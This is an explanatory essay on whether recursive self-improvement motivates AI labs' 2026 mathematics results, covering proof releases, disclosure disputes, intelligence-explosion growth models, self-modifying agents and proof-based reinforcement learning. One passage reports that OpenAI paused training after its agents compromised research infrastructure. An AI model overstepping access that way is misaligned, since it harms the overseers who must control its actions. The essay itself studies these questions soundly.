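# Whether recursive self-improvement explains why AI labs pursue frontier mathematics

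## What AI labs have done in mathematics and what they leave unexplained

During 2026 two American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, used language models to settle many open problems in mathematics. Two of these, the Riemann hypothesis and a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Most of the work used internal models that the companies have not released. The companies published proofs, often with some account of method and cost, but wrote much less about why they wanted them. One possible reason is that they expect mathematics to help with recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved systems do the next round of improvement better or faster.

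### Models, rewards and proof checkers

A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of existing writing. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the model towards the ones that scored well. Scoring is difficult for most tasks, since no program can reliably grade an essay or a business plan. It is easier in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether a numerical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. A training score that a program can compute reliably is called a verifiable reward.

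Labs also use computing power after training, while the model works on a problem. This is called test-time compute. The model may write out many pages of reasoning before it answers, or start again after a dead end. A lab can also run many copies at once as agents, which can execute programs, read files and pass messages to one another. The results of 2026 needed anywhere from a few hours of one model's work to nearly four days of work by ten thousand agents.

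Lean is a programming language for writing and checking proofs. A person or model writes the theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, which accepts the proof only if each step follows by rule. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) describes this work as "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, and few mathematicians did it. Models now do it in hours. Someone still has to check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the problem people care about, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Lean doesn't check whether an idea is new or whose it was, and this limitation caused trouble in August.

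### February to August

The year's first large test was First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from specialists in different fields. The setters had already solved them, so they were not quite frontier mathematics in the strict sense, which covers only research problems whose answers no one knows. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model that was still in training. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James Lee recalled that the model solved two at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI initially thought another attempt was probably right but withdrew that judgment after outside experts read it.

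Expert review was the main check on the proofs. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of proofs after expert feedback, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the exercise a "chaotic sprint" whose methodology left a lot to be desired, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

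In May, another unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs, among a given number of points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that this was a general-purpose model with no special training for mathematics, and that outside mathematicians checked the proof.

OpenAI released ten results on August 1. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits them to an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. They include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, and the first example of a group that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a certain way. The model also proved that any arithmetic formula for the permanent, a quantity computed from a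 square table of numbers, must have size of order at least n⁴/log n for an n-by-n table. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contain no "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step.

OpenAI says the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, at the prices it charged for its Sol model. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* also gives $2,000 as the total, which works out to about $200 a result. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, instead took the price to be just under $2,000 for each problem. The total covers the search for these ten solutions but leaves out problems on which the model failed, preparing the manuscripts and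 training the model.

Mathematicians who read the papers closely found ideas borrowed without proper credit. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and the key step in the result on groups combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but later reworded the claim. The borrowing doesn't affect whether the theorems are correct, but it matters for judging how large an advance the model made and for inferring its general ability from the results.

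Anthropic's contribution that month came out of a failure and concerned the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Each input at which the function equals zero adds finer detail about that distribution. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that determine the primes lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of those zeros, and an unreleased research version of Anthropic's model, Claude, raised the figure to 67.2%.

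Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* builds on an argument that Hugh Montgomery made in 1973. Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis so that he could treat a certain sum over the zeros as a sum of positive terms. The paper's proof does not need that assumption. It places all the zeros in a quadratic form, an algebraic object in which zeros on the critical line give rise to positive directions and zeros off the line to negative ones. An inequality about the rank of the form then shows how many zeros must be on the line. The theorem is slightly stronger than the headline claim, because it also shows that the zeros it counts are simple, meaning that none is repeated.

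Anthropic described the procedure in unusual detail. Jarred Sumner, a staff member but not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of Claude that each received a written brief. Sumner's own messages were mostly encouragement. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. According to Anthropic's account of the session, each subagent had to test its argument on a function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false, since an argument that also "proves" the hypothesis there must contain a mistake. Two of Anthropic's own mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and Claude and another staff member produced a Lean proof.

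### Navier–Stokes and the mass release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Millennium Prize question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that it need not. According to TVP World, the proof shows that an initially smooth fluid under a smooth external force can, within a finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations stop giving a smooth solution. OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof alongside *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

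The proof used AI on a new scale. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, running on an internal model that OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", the strongest model it had then released. GPT-6 Astra did the Lean work in another 17 hours. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which puts the output at roughly 130 billion tokens for this problem and 300 billion for all the problems tried in the same effort, including every open Millennium Prize Problem. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, though OpenAI's actual computing cost may well be lower. The proof took about four thousand times as many output tokens as Claude's result on the zeta function.

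How the model was trained and what it learned from remain unclear. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of its training to August 28, only four days before the Navier–Stokes effort began, which leaves open whether "training" means building a model from scratch or further training an existing one. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for most of a year, partly with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work before it was public. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models.

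A month later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by the same model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model solved roughly one in eleven, though the headline numbers do not show how families correspond to problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, so the Navier–Stokes effort is a poor guide to what a typical theorem required by the autumn. Many, but not all, of the proofs came with Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that results without one could have issues.

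OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean formalization, that specialists have found hard to understand. The conjecture, posed by Subhash Khot, says that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of a system of simple equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is intractable in general (NP-hard). The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks studying the write-up with Khot and other specialists, and described it as not especially readable to human mathematicians. *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (Aaronson, 2026) follows these efforts, which culminated in a three-hour public lecture that did not reach one part of the argument.

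### November

By November such announcements were coming every week or so, including from outside the big labs. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model inside its own research software to prove a conjecture about quantum computing that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. Lean verified the proof, and human experts have understood it. Aaronson could not say how much of the credit belonged to the software and how much to the model.

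On November 20 Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page explanation on his website, though the work behind it had generated more than 250,000 pages. He wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end and that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Anthropic, which had gone public the day before, did not answer the Associated Press's request for comment (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, ABC News, 2026). Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, called the announcement historic and said the institute's assessment would take time.

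### What mathematicians asked for, and what they got

Complaints about secrecy predate most of these results. According to UC San Diego, the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians that OpenAI acknowledged in its August post, grew partly out of concern that AI companies were not open about how their systems solve problems or what data they train on. After Navier–Stokes, more than two dozen Fields Medalists signed an open letter protesting the rush to solve problems. OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), also a member, stressed in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members take no money for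 the work and, apart from ordinary confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

AGMAI drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians for *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which first asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models. OpenAI declined, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If labs continue, AGMAI asks them to disclose, with every result, the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how they came to use AI on that problem and, when they release many results at once, how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

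The year's releases cover that list unevenly. OpenAI named the model behind the August results but called the others internal models, and Anthropic referred to a "research version" of Claude. Anthropic disclosed more about its prompts than OpenAI did. It quoted Sumner's messages and published transcripts, though Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), the record of a single subagent, omits the text of the model's thinking. For First Proof, OpenAI provided examples that imitate its exchanges with the model, and for the August results it published the model's own account of how it reached each proof. Willison still wanted the actual prompts. The October release included ten summaries of reasoning for 722 manuscripts.

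Disclosure improved most on failures. OpenAI's August announcement omitted the number of problems Astra had tried and failed to solve, so readers could not tell whether it solved most of the problems it attempted or one in a thousand. The October figure of 4,000 attempts partly fills this gap, but it would be more useful with an account of how hard the unsolved problems were.

The published figures, given in tokens or hours of ChatGPT Pro, cover only the computation used to find a proof. They exclude the cost of training the model, which serves many other purposes, and the salaries of the labs' mathematicians. They therefore give outsiders only a loose lower bound on what a lab is willing to spend on mathematics. That bound is about $200 for a typical August result and several million dollars, at public prices, for Navier–Stokes.

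The largest omission is the labs' reason for running mathematics programmes at all. A lab could comply fully with AGMAI's list, explaining how it obtained each theorem and why it picked that problem over another, without giving this reason. OpenAI has made short statements about testing its models and speeding up science, but they are compatible with several quite different plans. A company might use its best unreleased model on the Hodge conjecture to find out how good the model is, to impress customers and investors, to please the mathematicians it has hired, or because it expects the same abilities to produce the next model.

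## What recursive self-improvement means and how mathematics could feed it

The expectation that one model's abilities will help produce the next rests on an idea from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later gave recursive self-improvement a stricter meaning, in which a change counts only if it expands a system's capacity to improve, not just its ability at some task.

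*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive self-improvement can involve a whole research organisation, including AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Good's argument does not require a single program that rewrites its own code, so the word "self" is a little misleading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to mean only that AI contributes to AI research and that the resulting systems contribute more. They might write better code, design better chips, produce better training data, or divide work among many agents.

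### What the term leaves out

A single improvement, however large, is not recursive. If a model finds a way to train networks with 20% less computing power, but its successor is no better at finding such savings, the lab gets a one-time saving of 20%.

Training a model on its own outputs is also not enough to count as recursive self-improvement. In a method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, and the developers train it on the reasoning that led to right answers. They can repeat this many times, and the model gets better at the problems, but the training procedure, which people wrote, stays the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, puts such methods in a different category from agents that rewrite their own code and from systems that carry out AI research. It also notes that all these categories depend on a reliable signal of whether a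 change was an improvement. Mathematics comes up so often in the discussion partly because few signals are as reliable as a proof checker's.

AI that speeds up human researchers is a harder case. In ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. If that help doubles researchers' output and stays at that level, the AI is a useful tool, like a good compiler. The process becomes recursive when better models help more, and the extra help is enough to produce still better models. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above the threshold, which isn't set at any particular level of intelligence, a small gain in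 AI's research ability adds enough research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress.

The labs do not agree on a definition of recursive self-improvement. ABC News reports that some use the term for any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only for AI that does the work with full autonomy. On the loosest definition, every large lab already practises it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says that no such system exists yet.

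### Self-improvement by proof and by test

One early design for a self-improving machine relied on mathematics for every step. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part interacts with the outside world and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code, what is known about its environment and the quantity it should maximise, typically the total reward expected over the rest of its lifetime.

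The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace any part of the old code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes continuing to search for something better, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting.

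Schmidhuber acknowledged that this rigour limits the machine. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine cannot adopt improvements that would work but whose benefit it cannot prove. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find. The theorems it needs are also about its own code, so a proof about the zeros of the zeta function would be useless to it unless the result happened to make some part of that code faster.

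Two decades later, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with a test, because they thought proof was hopeless in practice. For example, a new software tool might help one language model and hinder another, and nobody can prove from axioms which will happen. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model inside a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own performance on programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one later.

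Scores rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains were smaller when the researchers had the original agent make all the modifications. Later agents were evidently better than the original at improving agents, so the process was recursive to that extent.

It was also narrow, because the language model inside the agents stayed frozen, as did the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The system improved the software around a model, and ordinary model releases have since surpassed its results. Anthropic reports that models now score close to 100% on SWE-bench. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descent. *Hyper Algorithm Design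 Agent* (2026) names two others, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit their own procedure for making changes.

Zhang and colleagues chose programming because modifying a coding agent is itself a programming task, so a higher programming score is also some evidence that the agent is better at modifying itself. Theorem proving has no such direct connection to self-modification, so if a model proves more theorems than its predecessor, someone still has to show that the skill helps to build AI.

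### A simple growth model

Whether feedback of this kind speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly research gets harder. Economists have a standard way to describe this. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how much work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let I stand for all the research effort that has gone into it so far. The simplest version says that

A = I^r

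where r, the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. As long as people do the research, effort grows about as fast as labs can hire. Once AI does it, better software means more or faster researchers on the same chips, so effort arrives at a rate equal to A.

To double A, the total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it. Meanwhile the effort arrives twice as fast, because A has doubled. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three go as follows:

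| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | about 15 |
| 1 | equally long | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 90 |

When r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than two years, which is physically impossible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of computation. Nobody knows how far off those limits are, and a lot could happen before AI reaches them.

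A single discovery also differs from recursion in this model. Suppose a theorem leads to a training method that doubles A overnight, when ordinary research would have taken six months. The next two doublings still take 12 and 24 months if r is 0.5, or 4.2 and 3 months if r is 2. In both cases the lab is six months ahead and r is unchanged. A more valuable discovery might double A and leave just as many ideas still to find. With r at 0.5, the next three doublings would take 3, 6 and 12 months, which is much faster, but each would still take twice as long as the one before.

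A theorem can thus raise A, but mathematics would alter r only if it made later discoveries in AI systematically easier. Once a model can do a researcher's job, however, research effort grows with A instead of with hiring. If work on mathematics helps labs reach that point sooner, its effect could be much larger than that of any theorem.

### Estimates of r

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r and adds a new one. The earlier estimates come from Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

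| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | computing needed to run models at a fixed level, combined with training data | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
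| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Tadepalli's own figure is 1.07, which is the ratio, on a logarithmic scale, of growth in efficiency to growth in research staff. Efficiency at a fixed level of performance has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff at the leading labs by a factor of about 2.4. A slightly lower estimate of efficiency growth would put the ratio below 1.

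The data are poor. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by the number of people who published in a field. Chan and colleagues add that the historical figures come from years when computing power grew very fast, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of the extra hardware. That would make the estimates too high. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same ratio, finds the evidence inconclusive and recommends preparing for accelerating growth anyway.

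Even if r were known exactly, the speed of progress would still depend on the model used. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get an r of about 1.39, and calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, making progress ten times faster after about 17 months. For the same r, the simple formula gives 82% and about 23 months, because it assumes that doubling the research workforce exactly doubles the pace of progress, while in Chan and colleagues' calculation it can more than double the pace. In Tadepalli's model it at most doubles the pace, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts.

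All these calculations treat research mainly as labour. Chan and colleagues also list other factors that could slow progress: the computing power needed for experiments, tasks that resist automation and the months a large training run takes. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion.

Tadepalli objects to the simple model for a different reason. The model implies that enough first-year students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's version, AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks and, at the same time, get more research on those tasks out of a given amount of computing power. If only the share grows quickly, the same computing power is spread across more tasks, and if only efficiency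 improves quickly, people remain the bottleneck on whatever AI cannot do. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though Tadepalli declines to call that figure a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

### The argument for mathematics

The self-improvement explanation says that labs pursue frontier mathematics because they expect it to help AI improve AI. Set out in full, it needs four premises:

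1. Labs aim to automate AI research.
2. Work on mathematics helps them to do so.
3. The help is large compared with what the same money and computing power would achieve elsewhere.
4. The labs believe this and act on it.

Mathematics could contribute to recursive self-improvement in four ways. Labs could develop training methods on mathematics, which offers verifiable rewards, and reuse them on other tasks. A model trained on proofs could also reason better about code or experiments. New theorems could speed up computing, for instance through a faster way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Finally, a system that can sustain a long mathematical investigation might be able to do the same in AI research.

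The routes act on different parts of the growth model. Theorems are the clearest way to raise efficiency, which Tadepalli finds to be the scarcer quantity. They could also help when computing power is short, since Chan and colleagues mention algorithmic progress that needs no experiments as one way around such a shortage. Producing AI researchers acts on the share of tasks that AI can do. Training and transfer could affect both, since Tadepalli counts doing a familiar task better as a gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives some support to the case for training, as it suggests that most software progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms. Checked proofs are unusually clean data, but they improve abilities outside mathematics only if the skill transfers.

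A lab could pursue mathematics because it believed in one of the four routes, even if none of them works. Recursive self-improvement would then explain the lab's conduct, although the strategy would fail. Mathematics could also help AI research a great deal while labs pursue it for some other reason. Experiments on transfer therefore test whether the strategy would work. They give outsiders only indirect evidence of motive, by indicating what a well-informed lab would probably believe.

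#### Training on mathematics and solving open problems

Labs change their models by training them on mathematics. They also use trained models to work on open problems, which does not by itself change the models. Training does not require unsolved problems, because exercises and competition questions are plentiful and have known answers. A lab that wanted only better reasoning could use those alone.

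Recursive self-improvement is therefore a less direct explanation for the results that made the news. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem could feed back into AI development if OpenAI trained later models on the transcripts, or if it learned how to coordinate agents on a long project. The company might also have wanted to know what its model could do before relying on it in research. The distinction between the two activities is less clear for the First Proof attempts in February, because OpenAI's model was still in training. But OpenAI was using mathematics to track the model's progress, which a lab might do whatever it intended the model for.

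#### How much of the motive, and at what price

The claim that labs do mathematics because it helps AI improve AI could mean that they would not do it otherwise, or only that this is one reason among several. The first reading is wrong if publicity or the wishes of the staff would have been reason enough. The second is easy to believe and hard to refute, since a company that expects AI to transform its own research will probably expect some benefit from almost any difficult reasoning task. It is more useful to ask how much less mathematics a lab would do if it expected no help with AI research.

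A lab needs almost no motive to spend $200 on finding a theorem. The Navier–Stokes effort and the attempts that went with it cost $15 million at public prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use was consuming more than $7,000 of tokens a day. A hundred such researchers would use $15 million of tokens in about three weeks. For a company with that level of spending, $15 million is noticeable but not large enough to prove a strategic purpose.

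Computing power used for a mathematics project could be moved to other work within days. When OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model on August 7 for security reasons, Astra's share of the computing power for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models. Testing the third premise therefore requires comparing mathematics with training on programming tasks or with experiments on AI itself, both of which are closer to the goal. The figures OpenAI published in September don't include that comparison.

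### Earlier statements of the idea

Some researchers saw mathematics as a way to more general AI before the results of 2026. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed training a system to do autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into formal statements that a computer can check. The system would learn from the enormous existing literature with little human help. Better translations would give a theorem prover more to practise on, and a better prover would in turn help judge the translations. Szegedy expected such a system to acquire general reasoning ability, with uses in writing software as well as in mathematics.

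This is an ambitious training loop, but the system in it does not do AI research. Szegedy's argument covers training and transfer. To be an argument about recursive self-improvement, it would also need a step from general reasoning to the design of better AI.

Several startups later took up similar ideas. Harmonic describes its goal as mathematical superintelligence. Axiom comes closer to the self-improvement explanation, since it presents an AI mathematician as the start of a reasoning system that improves itself. Szegedy later helped found another, Math Inc. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, attributes the commercial interest to a growing belief that general intelligence needs both the insights of machine learning and the precision of mathematics.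 That, too, is a claim about intelligence in general, and a company can hold it without any plan for AI to build AI. A startup that sells mathematical reasoning also has an obvious interest in saying that mathematics leads to everything else.

Quanta Magazine also reports on a theorem more closely related to how AI is trained. A neural network is trained by adjusting it step by step to reduce its errors, much as a walker might find the bottom of a valley by always heading downhill. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov devised a faster method in which each step also depends on the steps before it, but nobody could prove that it always settles at the lowest point instead of overshooting forever. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to prove a simplified version in about twelve hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. Ryu checked the model's attempts, kept the correct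 parts and fed them back. Nesterov's method matters to AI, but the theorem confirms that it works and does not make training cheaper. A few months later Ryu took leave from UCLA and joined OpenAI.

### Do labs aim to automate AI research?

OpenAI has openly said that it aims to build AI that can do AI research. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called these objectives the "core thrust of our research program".

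On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the September target for a research intern, by which it meant a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. OpenAI reported that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them at public prices.

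It is less clear how much the agents could do alone. In the previous six months, more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, report that GPT-6 still failed some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. These failures do not contradict the announcement, because the definition requires only work "under human direction". But they show that OpenAI set itself a fairly modest test, and the company relied on its own measurements to decide the result.

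The harder target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance both AI capabilities and the methods for keeping AI aligned with human intentions. This target is at least in line with recent trends. The length of tasks that AI can complete has lately been doubling about every three months, and Chan and colleagues extrapolate that AI would manage research projects of several months by mid-2028.

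Anthropic presents automation more as a trend it is part of than as a target with a date. It says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that recursive self-improvement is possible but not inevitable. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. In one standard exercise, Anthropic asks a model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

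Other labs have said less, but their statements are similar. Google told the evaluation group METR that it uses AI to varying degrees in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models, according to ABC News.

These statements establish a qualified aim. OpenAI writes that its reasons for building an automated researcher do not necessarily mean it should pursue "rapid RSI", and that it does not yet know how to get all the way there safely. In the summer it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after its agents had compromised research infrastructure. A company that pauses training for safety reasons may still want automated research very much, but it is not pursuing it regardless of the risks.

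The labs also agree that AI does not yet direct the research. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to follow up, and high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents produce. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort. Its models are improving at small decisions of this kind. In 129 research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a better next step than the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic selected these sessions because the human choice had room for improvement, so the figures are weak evidence of how the models compare with researchers on an ordinary day. Research taste is the ability that labs most need in their models if AI is to take over the research.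 Work on open problems in mathematics would therefore be most valuable to them if it taught a model to choose its own questions, but people chose the problems in most of the year's mathematics.

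## How models train on mathematics with checked proofs

Training on verifiable rewards has the most published evidence of the four routes from mathematics to better AI. Several groups have built working training loops that need little human help. These loops depend on a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and much of the research since 2024 has gone into finding such problems.

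### One round of training

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model makes several independent attempts at one problem, such as a question with a known numerical answer or a theorem stated in Lean. A checker typically scores each attempt 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the training program uses these scores to adjust the model.

The size of each adjustment comes from a formula. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024. Older methods train a second network to predict how well the model ought to do. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. As *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, it gives each attempt an "advantage" based on the average and the spread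 of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The program therefore pushes the model towards each success three times as hard as it pushes the model away from each failure. If only one attempt succeeded, its advantage would be about 2.65, so the program pushes harder towards a rare success. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

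The advantage applies to an attempt as a whole, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as a sound argument. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at different points and checking whether the answer changes. It concludes that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the answer depends on the reasoning. Lean partly solves this problem because it rejects any proof with an invalid step.

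### Why a famous conjecture is a poor exercise

If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains any success is 1 − 0.9999^64, or about 0.6%. A lab would need about 157 such groups, on average, to get one correct proof. By contrast, if the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 90% chance of containing both a success and a failure. Developers therefore choose problems that the model solves some of the time. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), which trains a model to write Lean proofs, kept only problems that the model had solved between 2 and 16 times in 32 tries.

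Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, measured what happens without easier problems. A model that had proved 11.4% of a large collection of formal statements made 2.5 million attempts at the remaining 79,000 or so. Of these, 131 attempts were correct, about one in 19,000, and training on so few proofs had almost no effect. Dong and Ma also examined 20 unproved statements from the collection by hand and found that 13 could not be proved, often because the translation into formal language or the original problem had left out an assumption.

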